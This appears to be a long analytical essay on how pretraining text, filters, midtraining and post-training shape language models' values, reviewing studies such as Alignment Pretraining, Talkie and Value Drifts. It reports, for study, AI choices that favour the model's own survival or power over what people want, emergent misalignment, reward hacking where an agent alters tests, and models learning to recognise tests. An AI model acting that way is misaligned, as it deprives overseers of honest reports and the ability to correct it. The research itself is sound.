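Unequal filtering doesn't necessarily change a corpus's politics much. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) compared the political content of non-overlapping corpora and found an average correlation of 0.96. The paper concludes that curation largely preserves a corpus's political orientation. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by a factor of 1.6 to 6.2. The datasets can differ this much despite the high correlation, because two corpora can be perfectly correlated even if one is consistently further to the left. Filtering may not be the reason for the spread, since some of the datasets were for post-training.

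The same paper reports a correlation of 0.91 between the political stance of Olmo 3's midtraining data and that of its base model. If the text influences a model's politics this strongly, a left-leaning source that passes most developers' filters could help explain why most assistants lean left.

Developers share filters, which may also make their models more alike. *Apertus* trains its model on both FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Edu, which were made by applying the same education classifier to two different versions of Common Crawl. It also exempts both datasets from its own toxicity filter, on the grounds that the education classifier is selective enough. If that classifier selects too little of some group's writing, every model trained on its selections will have the same gap.

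The influence of such classifiers may now be spreading beyond English. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) adapts the classifiers used to filter FineWeb-Edu and DCLM to other languages and keeps the top 10% of documents. On two benchmarks, the adapted education classifier did about as well as a baseline built for many languages, so the paper concludes that the adaptation introduces no bias. The comparison can't detect a bias that both methods share, such as a preference for the kind of people who write educational pages.

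### Talkie

Selecting text by date changes whose writing a model learns from far more than any quality filter does. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They chose that date because earlier works are in the public domain in the United States. The corpus contains books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. They point out that modern language models are all closely related because they learn from the web. Talkie is a useful natural experiment because it is one of the few exceptions.

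Talkie's answers to the World Values Survey differ from those of current models in the direction its training text would suggest. According to passages from The Economist quoted in *More biases of AI models* (Why Evolution Is True, 2026), its answers rated God as extremely important, described it as "very proud to be a citizen of Great Britain", and showed stronger support for law and order than those of any frontier model in the test. Il Post describes Talkie as more conservative and less secular than current models, though less traditional than Latin American and African countries.

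The corpus Levine and colleagues used for Talkie differs from a modern one in more than age. In 1930, a text usually had to get past an editor, a court or a patent office before anyone printed it. The corpus therefore has nothing like the web's forums, where anyone can post, and its writers were probably more educated than the public of their time.

The text also contains many errors, because software transcribed all of it from scans of printed pages. In the developers' experiments, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions were only 30% as efficient as models trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Such errors could make a model's answers less consistent, but there is no obvious reason they would make it more religious.

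Post-training is harder to rule out as an influence on Talkie's values. To avoid using modern chatbot conversations, Levine and colleagues made example requests and answers from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. A Victorian etiquette manual could easily make a model more deferential. The team then trained Talkie to give answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred, and finally trained it on selected conversations between Talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. The developers accept that this makes Talkie less true to its period. An earlier, smaller version spoke in listicles after this kind of training.

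Some modern text also got through the filter, so Talkie has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. These leaks and the training with Claude may help explain why Talkie is less traditional than some present-day countries. Another possible reason is that the writers of 1930 were less traditional than their neighbours. The survey began only in 1981, so we can't compare Talkie with people of its own period.

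Part of the gap between Talkie and current assistants may also come from the different characters they portray. Talkie's pride in being British suggests that it answers the survey as a human citizen, since text from before 1931 contains no AI assistants. ChatGPT learned from a web full of writing about AI assistants, and developers then trained it to be one.

The developers also trained a "modern twin" on FineWeb, which allows a better comparison. According to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, the models' download page, the twin has the same architecture and used the same amount of computation. Asking both base models the survey questions would rule out size and post-training as explanations for any difference in their answers. Separating the effect of the text's date from that of its genre would require a third model, trained on modern books and newspapers.

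### Stories about good and bad AI

*Alignment Pretraining* comes closer to isolating the effect of the text. In it, researchers trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. The first learned from an unfiltered corpus. For the second, they used a blocklist to remove documents about AI, along with unfavourable mentions of intelligent non-human characters, such as HAL 9000. This removed 9.3% of the pretraining text, which they replaced with repeats of other documents. The third and fourth learned from the unfiltered corpus plus about 1% of synthetic documents, including news articles, research papers and stories. AI systems faced with important decisions behaved badly in the third model's synthetic documents and well in the fourth's.

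The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between two actions in thousands of imagined situations. One action was always "misaligned", meaning that it served the AI's own power or survival at the expense of what people wanted. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal either to the developers' specification or to the current AI's own values. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The researchers wrote none for the remaining 1,503.

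| Training text | Base model, questions with matching documents | Base model, other questions | After post-training, questions with matching documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Without text about AI | 31% | 22% | Well above 9% |
| With added bad AI | 51% | 40% | Between 9% and 34% |
| With added good AI | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The percentages show how often the models chose the misaligned action. The post-training figures come from a test that prompted the model to be helpful, harmless and honest, so some of the fall from 45% to 34% is due to the prompt rather than the training.

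Removing ordinary web text about AI lowered the rate of bad choices from 45% to 31%, so that text evidently made the base model more likely to choose badly. But a model that ignored the content of the two options would choose badly 50% of the time. The rates of 45% and 51% could therefore mean that a model had almost no overall preference, or that it chose badly in some kinds of situation and well in others. Only the model with the added good examples strongly favoured one kind of option.

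That model's result also held on questions for which the researchers had written no documents, so the model is unlikely to have simply memorised answers. However, both sets of questions came from writing about AI safety, and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote all the questions.

The added documents made up only 1% of the text, but they may have supplied most of the passages relevant to questions such as whether an AI should resist being shut down, which ordinary text rarely describes. If that explains their large effect, the bad examples should have been about as powerful as the good ones, and they weren't. The good examples divided the odds of a misaligned choice by about eight. If the bad examples had multiplied the odds by eight, the rate of misaligned choices would have risen to 87% instead of 51%. Perhaps a model trained on stories about rogue machines learns how rogue machines behave but doesn't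 apply this to an ordinary assistant.

All four models then went through the same post-training, on about two million example conversations followed by pairs of better and worse answers. The gap between the unfiltered model and the one with good examples shrank only from 36 points to 25. But the model with added bad examples became less misaligned than the unfiltered one. *Alignment Pretraining* suggests that exposure to more bad behaviour early on may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. If so, developers can't predict how an assistant will behave from the proportion of good and bad examples in its pretraining text alone.

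Timing also matters. In one version, the researchers left pretraining and midtraining unchanged and added the good examples only in a final billion tokens, half of them synthetic. After post-training, this model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time. A model given about ten times as many synthetic documents, spread throughout training, chose it 13.2% of the time.

These experiments show that training text can change what a model does when it plays an AI assistant. They provide less evidence about values such as fairness or loyalty, because every added document was about how AI systems behave. Most developers' recent corpora presumably contain the same news reports and science fiction about AI, so their models may start out predicting similar behavior from an assistant.

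### Compassion for animals

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, tested compassion for animals. They chose this value partly because developers rarely address it in post-training, which makes the effect of new text easier to see. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite write about 3,000 documents, such as institutional reports, that never told the reader to care about animals. Instead, the documents linked being a helpful, harmless and honest AI with concern for animals, and described considering animal welfare as a way to get better results.

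The researchers compared two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. One learned from these documents by predicting the next token, as in midtraining, and the other learned from example questions with compassionate answers. On ANIMA, a set of 26 questions about situations such as farming and urban planning, the version that learned from documents scored 77% and the other scored 40%.

The comparison was uneven, as Brazilek and Tidmarsh acknowledge. The documents contained 5.12 million tokens, while the second model learned only from the answers in its examples, which contained 0.19 million. The scoring may also have favoured the documents, because Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote them and judged the models' answers. Gemini may have rated the document-trained model highly because that model had picked up Gemini's way of reasoning about animals.

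The version that had learned from documents lost its advantage over the other after the researchers trained both on 5,000 examples of ordinary requests and answers unrelated to animals.

In a follow-up, *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tested whether the subject of the later training matters. They took a Llama model already trained on the compassion documents, then trained one copy on 5,000 general requests, such as questions and creative writing, and another on 5,000 programming tasks. All of the later training was in English.

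| Later training | Compassion for animals, English | Compassion for animals, other languages | General moral reasoning, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | 38.6% | 58.0% |
| General requests | 35.7% | 22.9% | 46.4% |
| Programming | 65.2% | 48.6% | 71.9% |

Training on general requests greatly reduced the models' compassion scores, while training on programming tasks did not. The small rise in English scores after programming training was not statistically significant. Seawell and colleagues suggest that training in helpfulness changes the same internal representations that the model uses to express compassion, and that training in programming changes them little.

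However, the study has no control model that skipped the compassion documents, so it is hard to tell whether the general requests weakened a value or taught the model to give less thoughtful answers. The second explanation has some support, because scores for general moral reasoning also fell, and the model dropped from 100% to 50% on the part of the animal test that measures humility about what one knows. If a control model lost as many points, that would suggest that general requests reduce moral reasoning whatever its source.

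The researchers also tried reinforcement learning with 1,500 prompts. On the full set of animal questions in all languages, the model scored 15.4% after training on general requests and 30.3% after training on programming. The original model's score on the same set works out to about 44%, so training on programming also reduced compassion, but by less. The two trained models learned from different reward models, which could explain some of the difference between them.

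The changes in *Alignment Pretraining* may have lasted longer because its models were trained on about 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents, roughly a thousand times as many as in the animal study. Training also updated parameters throughout those models, whereas the animal study trained only a small set of added parameters. The post-training in *Alignment Pretraining* also included examples of safe behaviour, which may have reinforced the effect of the good documents. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so we don't know which matters most.

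### Would this work in a frontier model?

These experiments used little text. Brazilek and Tidmarsh's 5.12 million tokens are about a twenty-thousandth of the text in Olmo 3's midtraining. But the documents came at the end of training and all expressed the same view. In a natural corpus, a passage that favours kindness to animals appears alongside hunting guides, recipes and opposing arguments. Filters probably have weaker effects than these experiments suggest, because they change the proportions of existing opinions rather than adding thousands of documents with one message.

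Training on synthetic documents is realistic, since developers of large models already do it in midtraining. *Alignment Pretraining* leaves open how many documents they would need. If the effect depends on the documents' share of the training text, matching the paper's 1% would take 60 billion tokens in a corpus of six trillion, the size of Olmo 3's. If it depends on the number of documents, the half-billion tokens that worked at the end of training might be enough, and they would be less than 0.01% of such a corpus.

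The paper cites evidence that tendencies from pretraining become harder to change as models and datasets grow, so values from the text might last longer in a frontier model. But they might instead be weaker, because frontier developers do far more post-training than the researchers did, including reinforcement learning on reasoning, which the paper didn't test. The researchers could also afford to train each model only once. Fehlauer and colleagues found that small models that differ only in their random seed can make noticeably different predictions. Chance is unlikely to explain the fall from 45% to 9%, but it might explain the rise from 45% to 51%.

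If text added late in pretraining affects large models as it does small ones, developers could give models different values even though most of their pretraining text is the same. Comparing the web pages in two companies' corpora would then reveal little about how similar their models' values are. The last few billion tokens before post-training, which companies rarely describe in detail, could matter more.

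## How far does post-training pull models apart?

Developers have much more control over post-training than over what people write on the web. They choose the example answers, decide what to reward, and increasingly publish documents about how their assistants should behave. These choices could make models' values more different or more alike than they were after pretraining.

### The same reward for two base models

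The simplest case is reward training with a KL penalty for drifting from the base model. As in the formula given earlier, the ideal new probability of an answer is proportional to its base probability times $\exp(\beta\, r(x,y))$, and a weaker penalty means a larger $\beta$. The reward therefore adds a fixed amount to the base model's log-odds between two answers $a$ and $b$:

$$\log\frac{\pi_r(a|x)}{\pi_r(b|x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(a|x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(b|x)} + \beta\,[r(x,a)-r(x,b)].$$

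Suppose that two base models choose "freedom" over "love" with probabilities 0.70 and 0.30. Their log-odds are 0.85 and −0.85, a gap of 1.69. Both developers then apply the same reward, which favours "love":

| Push towards "love" (log scale) | First model chooses "freedom" | Second model chooses "freedom" | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.69 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 1.69 |
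| 3 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 1.69 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.003 | 1.69 |

A weak reward for choosing "love" shifts both models but leaves an obvious difference between them. With a strong reward, both nearly always choose "love", and they would agree almost perfectly on a questionnaire. The original difference remains in the log-odds, and it could reappear if later training cancelled the effect of the reward. So if finished assistants agree on something that every developer rewards heavily, their agreement is poor evidence that their base models agreed.

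Weakening the penalty has the same effect as moving down the table. With no penalty, the formula no longer applies, and the best strategy is to give the highest-scoring answer every time. The base model then matters only because training starts there and may stop before it reaches that strategy. Stopping early can also change the gap when there is a penalty. If the first model completes the push of 1 and the second gets only halfway, they choose "freedom" with probabilities 0.46 and 0.21, and the gap shrinks to 1.19.

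### Reward models with leanings of their own

Developers usually build their reward models from language models, so two developers are unlikely to apply exactly the same reward. Christian and colleagues compared ten reward models and found that those built from Llama leaned towards agency (individual achievement), while those built from Gemma leaned towards communion (relationships). The reward models came from several developers, so differences in training data could partly explain this result.

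To isolate the effect of the base model, the researchers trained their own reward models from small instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Gemma, using the same settings and human preferences. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the models narrowed over about the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. They also tried between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from a second dataset. The choice of dataset made little difference, but more data narrowed the gap, and about 100,000 pairs removed most of it.

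That amount of data didn't remove the difference for every model. A reward model built on Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion even more than Gemma's did, and it still differed from Llama's after 100,000 pairs. Reward models that other researchers built on Llama and Gemma still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. However, those researchers used a method that deliberately preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its leanings.

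Because the experiments started from instruction-tuned models, the reward models could have inherited some of their leanings from Meta's and Google's post-training. Christian and colleagues found the same split in the pretrained versions of these two small models. They compared larger models only in their instruction-tuned versions, using 21 pairs of one Llama and one Gemma. In all 21, "Freedom" was more characteristic of Llama than "Love" was. The pairs reuse the same three Gemma models and seven Llama models, so they are weaker evidence than 21 independent comparisons would be.

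The difference also appeared to grow with size, though the way the researchers measured it may exaggerate this. If Gemma gives a word probability $p$ and Llama gives it $q$, the word's score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\log q-\log p).$$

Suppose Llama outputs "Freedom" half the time. If Gemma's probability of outputting it falls from 5% to 0.5%, the score nearly doubles, from 0.63 to 1.16, although the gap between the two models' probabilities grows only from 45 to 49.5 percentage points. A larger Gemma that merely puts more probability on its most likely answer would therefore look much less like Llama by this score.

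The results for moral foundations are less clear. As answers to "the greatest thing ever", Llama-based reward models ranked words about fairness and authority higher, while Gemma-based ones ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. If these differences reflected values, they should reverse when the question is about the worst thing. The difference reversed for care but stayed the same for authority, loyalty and sanctity. For those three, the scores may simply reflect the words themselves rather than the values they name.

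The split between agency and communion did reverse, so it remains the better evidence that models inherit leanings and that different families inherit different ones. If each company builds its reward model from its own base model, the base model's leaning affects the assistant twice, first as the assistant's starting point and again through the reward model. In the example above, suppose the first company's reward model raises the log-odds of "love" by 0.5 and the second's by 1.5. The assistants then choose "freedom" with probabilities 0.59 and 0.09. Both companies rewarded "love", but the gap in log-odds between their assistants has grown from 1.69 to 2.69.

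### Example answers and preference pairs

*Value Drifts* compares the effects of different stages of post-training. The researchers started with two Llama 3 and two Qwen3 base models and trained each on example answers from either WildChat, which contains real conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, or Alpaca, which contains synthetic instructions and answers. At regular points in training, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as abortion and immigration, and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer was supportive, neutral or opposed.

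SFT on these examples changed the models' stances quickly. On immigration, the small Llama's share of neutral answers rose by 38 percentage points with WildChat and was close to its peak within the first tenth of training. With Alpaca, the neutral share hardly changed and support rose by 15 points. These results reflect the training data, since about 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive. Nobody designed either dataset to teach political opinions, and Alpaca may have taught the model a general tendency to support whatever a question mentions rather than a political opinion.

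Llama and Qwen models responded to the same examples in broadly the same way. Post-training can therefore make different families more alike when their developers use the same data. The neutrality that models learn from WildChat probably comes from GPT-3.5, so two companies that trained on WildChat would both be copying OpenAI's caution.

The researchers then trained the models on two popular sets of preference pairs and concluded that this caused "minimal to no" change in values. That conclusion seems too strong for some of their results. Depending on the training method, support rose by 5 to 11 points on abortion, but by up to 18 on immigration and up to 27 on climate change. Some of these changes are larger than the 15-point change they count as an effect of Alpaca.

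They have a good explanation for why the changes weren't larger. In most pairs, the preferred and rejected answers take the same side and differ in length or tone, so supporting a view earns about the same reward as opposing it. The difference $r(x,a)-r(x,b)$ in the formula is then close to zero, and the odds barely change.

To test this, the researchers wrote their own pairs of answers for 9,453 prompts, with one answer supporting a view and one opposing it. The result depended on the training method. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the model on the pairs without a separate reward model, raised the small Llama's support for immigration by 53 points when the preferred answers supported it. When the preferred answers opposed it, DPO moved the model only part of the way. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which uses a reward model and a KL penalty, hardly moved the model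 in either direction, but moved it more when the researchers weakened the penalty. Two companies could therefore train on the same preferences and produce models with different values.

In DPO, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, so under the ideal formula a smaller $\beta$ should let the model move further. *Value Drifts* reports the reverse. Perhaps training stopped well before the model reached the ideal solution, in which case the formula is a poor guide to how far real models move.

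Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* found that SFT was also decisive in a much larger model. The team trained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with only SFT after pretraining. These behaved much like the finished products on tests of moral dilemmas, harmful requests and cheating at programming, and on 50,000 prompts from real users. The team doesn't claim that this holds for other companies' models. One commenter suggested that Google's later safety training may just be weak. Another asked how much of the behaviour came from pretraining, which this comparison can't show because the SFT-only and finished versions had the same pretraining.

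Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, reports that removing the SFT examples that display an unwanted trait often works surprisingly poorly. It examines three traits that SFT gave Gemini but that other models lack, including negative emotion and confusion about the date. The remaining examples may carry a trait indirectly, as the number sequences did in subliminal learning. If so, a developer could give a model distinctive habits without being able to find the examples responsible.

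### Alignment data for one religious tradition

Developers can also use SFT to make a model's values different on purpose. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka et al., 2026) describes how seven scholars spent about a year building training data based on Islamic ethics, theology and law. The scholars asked several language models questions and kept the questions that at least one model answered unacceptably. They then wrote better answers or revised existing ones.

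Under their guidelines, answers should reason from Islamic sources where relevant, acknowledge legitimate disagreement among scholars, and question the assumptions in a prompt. An answer about individual rights, for instance, might first explain that the question assumes a particular idea of autonomy. The guidelines were not an attempt to represent what most Muslims think. They also draw on justice, honesty, compassion and the avoidance of harm, which many secular developers would endorse too.

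The data contained only about 2,800 example answers and 5,400 preference pairs. In a blind comparison on 150 new questions, experts preferred the model trained on the examples in 51.3% of judgments, the baseline in 14.4%, and neither in the rest. Adding the preference pairs brought no statistically significant improvement. This fits the finding in *Value Drifts* that most of the change comes from SFT, although here the pairs contrasted acceptable answers with ones the scholars had rejected for their content.

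The result shows that a few thousand examples can noticeably change how a model reasons about moral questions, but not how far the change extends. The experts judged whether answers fitted the framework, so a model could have done better by learning to set out scholarly disagreements properly, without changing which outcomes it favours. A test with paired choices, like those Mazeika and colleagues used, would help separate better reasoning within a tradition from new preferences.

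### Specifications and constitutions

Several companies now set out the values they want their models to have in a document called a model specification or constitution. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) summarises one way of training on such a document. The model revises its own answers to fit the document's principles and learns from the revisions. An AI system then uses the principles to judge further answers, and those judgments serve as the reward in further training.

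According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents both contain broad objectives, prohibitions and ways of settling conflicts, and both describe traits such as curiosity, honesty and care. Anthropic's latest constitution also explains the choice between rules, which are predictable but can go wrong in unforeseen cases, and judgment, which adapts better to new situations. The more a company leaves to the model's judgment, the more the model's behavior should depend on what it learned elsewhere, including in pretraining.

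Companies may agree on a list of values and still rank them differently. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues wrote more than 410,000 requests that set two reasonable values against each other. In one, a manager asks for a paragraph promising the board, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve IT costs. Doing so conflicts with giving sound business advice.

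Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale from 0 to 6 for each value, from answers that strongly oppose the value to answers that strongly favour it, and the researchers used the scales to score the models. They called disagreement high when the standard deviation of the scores was at least 1.5, which means that at least two models were three or more points apart. After removing similar requests, they counted those with high disagreement in several groups of models:

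| Models compared | Requests with high disagreement |
|---|---|
| All twelve | 43,960 |
| Five OpenAI models | 26,295 |
| Five Claude models | 20,790 |
| OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini only | 21,953 |

The counts show only roughly how common disagreement is, because the researchers favoured keeping contentious requests when they removed similar ones. Still, models from one company evidently disagree often, even when it has trained them all to follow the same specification.

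Some differences between the companies' models were consistent. In requests where the models disagreed strongly, Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity. Gemini and Grok more often expressed emotional depth and critical thinking, while OpenAI's models more often expressed efficiency and professional excellence. The companies' models overlapped on other values, such as business effectiveness. Zhang and colleagues note that pretraining data, post-training data and specifications could all contribute to the pattern, and their study can't separate their effects. The study also can't show how much the models differ in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the requests to be difficult.

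The documents themselves leave room for disagreement. OpenAI's specification, the only detailed one available at the time, tells models to assume that users have good intentions but also to avoid giving dangerous information. These principles conflict when a user asks for risky details that might be for research. Zhang and colleagues had three models from different companies judge whether answers from OpenAI's models followed the specification, and each pair of judges agreed on only 68% to 77% of the answers. In one case, the judges disagreed about whether the specification allowed a model to refuse to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of the Holocaust in slang and emojis.

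Two models given the same principles might still behave differently. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) tests this with principles that a language model had inferred from preference data. When two models both judged that a principle applied, they agreed on which answer it favoured 72.2% of the time. The paper concludes that a substantial part of the disagreement reflects real differences in interpretation. But when the test was repeated on one model, it gave the same answer only 80.5% of the time. About 20 of the 28 points of disagreement would therefore probably have occurred with a single model, which leaves about eight for differences between the models.

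Constitutions also change some values more than others. *MedConstBench* (2026) compares how ten models handle questions of medical ethics under four constitutions. Scores for beneficence, the duty to benefit the patient, were already high and barely changed. Scores for patient autonomy and justice started lower and changed the most. This could mean models share a commitment to beneficence that constitutions can't easily shift. It could also be that the beneficence scores had no room to rise and none of the constitutions tried to lower them.

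In other cases, models from several companies make similar choices that differ from what they predict people would do. In *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026), researchers gave six models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek scenarios in which someone witnesses a crime by a stranger, a friend or a relative. They asked whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and whether the model itself would. The models predicted that people would often protect those close to them, but their own decisions mostly followed what they called right, which was nearly always to report.

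If an assistant simply copied the behaviour described in human writing, its choices should have been closer to what it predicted people would do. The companies may all have trained their models to act on stated principles. But people also write more approvingly about reporting crimes than about concealing them, so pretraining could have the same effect. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it included no base models.

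Beltoft and colleagues want countries to write constitutions for their own models, with Denmark as their example. They worry that national models will otherwise adopt the norms of the leading companies. Each constitution would mark its provisions as settled, contested or deliberately left open, and include minority versions of the contested ones. If many countries did this, their models would probably still agree on widely accepted rights and differ most on the contested provisions. These differences would be useful because readers could see where they came from.

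### Do models drift back towards pretraining?

Some researchers think post-training changes models less permanently than it seems. Jiaming Ji and colleagues argued in 2025 that language models are elastic, meaning that fine-tuning a model further after post-training tends to return it to the behaviour it learned in pretraining. Their explanation is that pretraining uses vastly more data, so further training erases more of what the model learned in post-training than of what it learned in pretraining.

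If values behave this way, pretraining matters more than tests of finished assistants suggest. In the example with "freedom" and "love", the two assistants would move from 0.46 and 0.14 back towards 0.70 and 0.30, and would differ more visibly because their base models differed. On questions where the base models agreed, any difference that post-training introduced would shrink.

The available evidence is mostly about safety. Christian and colleagues cite work in which safeguards from pretraining withstood attacks better than safeguards developers added later. They also cite research that describes current safety training as "shallow". However, a model that loses a safeguard hasn't necessarily returned to an earlier set of values. Midtrained compassion for animals faded after unrelated fine-tuning, but that result is ambiguous for the same reason.

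A proper test would put the same value questions to a base model, to the assistant trained from it, and to that assistant after unrelated fine-tuning. If the fine-tuning moved answers back toward the base model's on many values, including some that post-training had raised and some it had lowered, the result would strongly support Ji and colleagues' explanation. If it moved all the values in the same direction, the change would look more like general damage.

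### Narrow training with broad effects

The formula for reward training treats every prompt separately, so if a developer rewards answers only on programming questions, the ideal solution leaves the odds between "freedom" and "love" unchanged. But real models use the same parameters for every prompt, so training on one subject can affect others. In the extreme case, training on insecure code led to emergent misalignment.

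The persona explanation of this effect has the same mathematical form as reward training. Each example multiplies the odds that the author is malicious, just as a reward multiplies the odds of an answer. In the earlier example, the probability of a malicious author started at 1% and each piece of insecure code multiplied the odds by 50. A second base model might start at 0.1%:

| Examples of insecure code | First model: probability of malice | Second model: probability of malice |
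|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 34% | 5% |
| 2 | 96% | 71% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 99.2% |

These models look very different after a small amount of narrow training, but the difference disappears with a little more. So if one company's training data contains a few bad examples and another's contains none, their assistants could behave very differently even if their base models were nearly identical. If both companies make the same mistake, their assistants may go wrong in the same way, because both learned from human writing which kinds of bad behaviour go together.

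Researchers used insecure code deliberately in the original experiment, but developers could cause a similar effect by accident. Beltoft and colleagues cite research that links emergent misalignment to reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing the task. For example, a programming agent might alter the tests instead of fixing the program. If training rewards this often enough, the model may learn dishonesty that extends beyond programming.

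### Long reinforcement learning on tasks

Developers now use a great deal of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and other tasks with checkable answers. The reward depends on whether the answer is correct and usually has nothing to do with values, so the ideal solution would leave inherited values unchanged. But long training may take a model far from its starting point, especially if the penalty for moving away is weak, and task rewards could also change values through reward hacking.

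OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a preliminary test on a model the size of its o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy of a pretrained model on about 340 million tokens of the synthetic stories and articles about well-behaved AI from *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained a second copy on the same amount of text about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. All three then went through the same SFT and reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The researchers left out safety training so that it wouldn't hide the effect of the documents.

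On multiple-choice questions like the situations in the documents, the three models still ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller than in *Alignment Pretraining*. In more realistic conversations, the two models trained on extra documents usually scored about the same. The one trained on bad examples even did better on a test of concern for human wellbeing, and the one trained on good examples did better on a test of blackmail. On agentic tasks, including some that gave the models an incentive to cheat at programming, all three had similar average scores.

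On every conversation test, scores with either kind of document were at least as high as scores with none. The researchers suggest that documents about AI alignment may make the subject more prominent to a model, however the AI in the story behaves. They also warn that such documents might teach a model to recognise tests, which would raise its scores without improving its behaviour elsewhere.

This result weakens the case that adding a little text late in training gives a model lasting values. It is much weaker evidence about values from pretraining itself, because all three copies had the same pretraining. They differed only in 340 million tokens, so we would expect them to behave similarly at the end if the shared corpus and shared later training mattered most. *Alignment Pretraining* had found more durable effects, but it used far more synthetic text and no reinforcement learning on reasoning.

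Continued reinforcement learning improved the scores on every conversation test except blackmail, although the training tasks were only mathematics, programming and reasoning. In Google's comparison, by contrast, Gemini's later training made little difference to its results. Gemini's SFT had already taught it how an assistant should behave, whereas OpenAI had left out safety training, so later stages had more to change.

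Researchers could test whether inherited values survive by giving base models from several families the same long reinforcement learning and measuring the gap between agency and communion throughout. If the gap stayed constant in log-odds, the values would have survived. If it closed while the models were learning only mathematics and programming, the shared tasks would be making the models alike, and agreement between future assistants would be weaker evidence of a common origin in text.

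## Can a shared corpus do for AI what a shared genome does for humans?

The human genome gives people much the same emotions and ways of learning wherever they grow up. Overlapping training text could do the same for language models only if it affected a model roughly as genes affect a person. In most respects it doesn't, though some of the differences make common values more likely.

### Genome and corpus compared

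The human genome is about three billion letters long. Each letter is one of four, which takes two bits to record, so the whole sequence fits into about 750 megabytes. At a typical four bytes of text per token, Olmo 3's six trillion pretraining tokens come to about 24 terabytes, or about 32,000 times as much.

| | Genome | Corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 750 megabytes | Tens of terabytes |
| Contents | Instructions for building a learner | What earlier learners wrote |
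| Influence on the mind | Indirect, through brain growth and feelings of reward | Direct, through every parameter |
| Influence on values | Makes some likely and others close to impossible | Makes some likelier than others |
| Each new individual | Inherits genes but nothing its parents learned | Starts from random parameters, or from a copy of a trained model |

A brain has about 100 trillion connections, too many for the genome to list even at one bit each. Astral Codex Ten notes that the genome leaves out even useful knowledge such as how to walk and which animals are most nutritious. Genes instead influence how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding. A corpus supplies a great deal to learn, but the learning method comes from the developers' training code.

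Genes also seem to limit what a person can be raised to value. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI whose only task is to duplicate a strawberry, and Quintin Pope replies that nobody could raise a child to care about that and nothing else. A corpus sets no such limit, because a base model gives every possible answer some probability, and enough examples or reward can raise that probability. But Pope expects it to be far easier to train a model towards goals that people often pursue in the training text.

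The last row of the table depends on what counts as an individual. A new base model must learn everything again from text, as a child must learn a language. But all conversations with the same version of ChatGPT start from identical parameters, so the models in any two of them are more alike than twins. Companies that build on the same base model also inherit everything it has learned. In this respect a base model is more like a genome than a corpus is, because developers copy it exactly and then train each copy differently.

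Two people's genomes match at about 99.9% of positions, and different companies' corpora are unlikely to overlap that much. But such percentages are a poor guide to how alike two minds are, since humans and chimpanzees match at nearly 99% of the positions that biologists can line up.

### The evolutionary bottleneck

Soares and Yudkowsky think people are kind partly because the genome is small. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another page on the website for their book, they argue that evolution could influence brains only through the small set of genes that people inherit. Our ancestors did better if they looked like good friends. Genes could do this more simply by making someone a real friend than by encoding a full guide to faking friendship, which would have to cover every occasion on which betrayal is safe. Honesty is similar, because people had to look honest before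 they were clever enough to work out when they could get away with lying.

Suppose, for illustration, that a disposition to be a real friend takes 1,000 bits of genetic information, while a guide to faking friendship covers 10,000 situations at 20 bits each, or 200,000 bits in total. Soares and Yudkowsky say that natural selection could accumulate only a handful of bits per generation. At two bits per generation, the disposition would take 500 generations and the guide would take 100,000, or about 2.5 million years.

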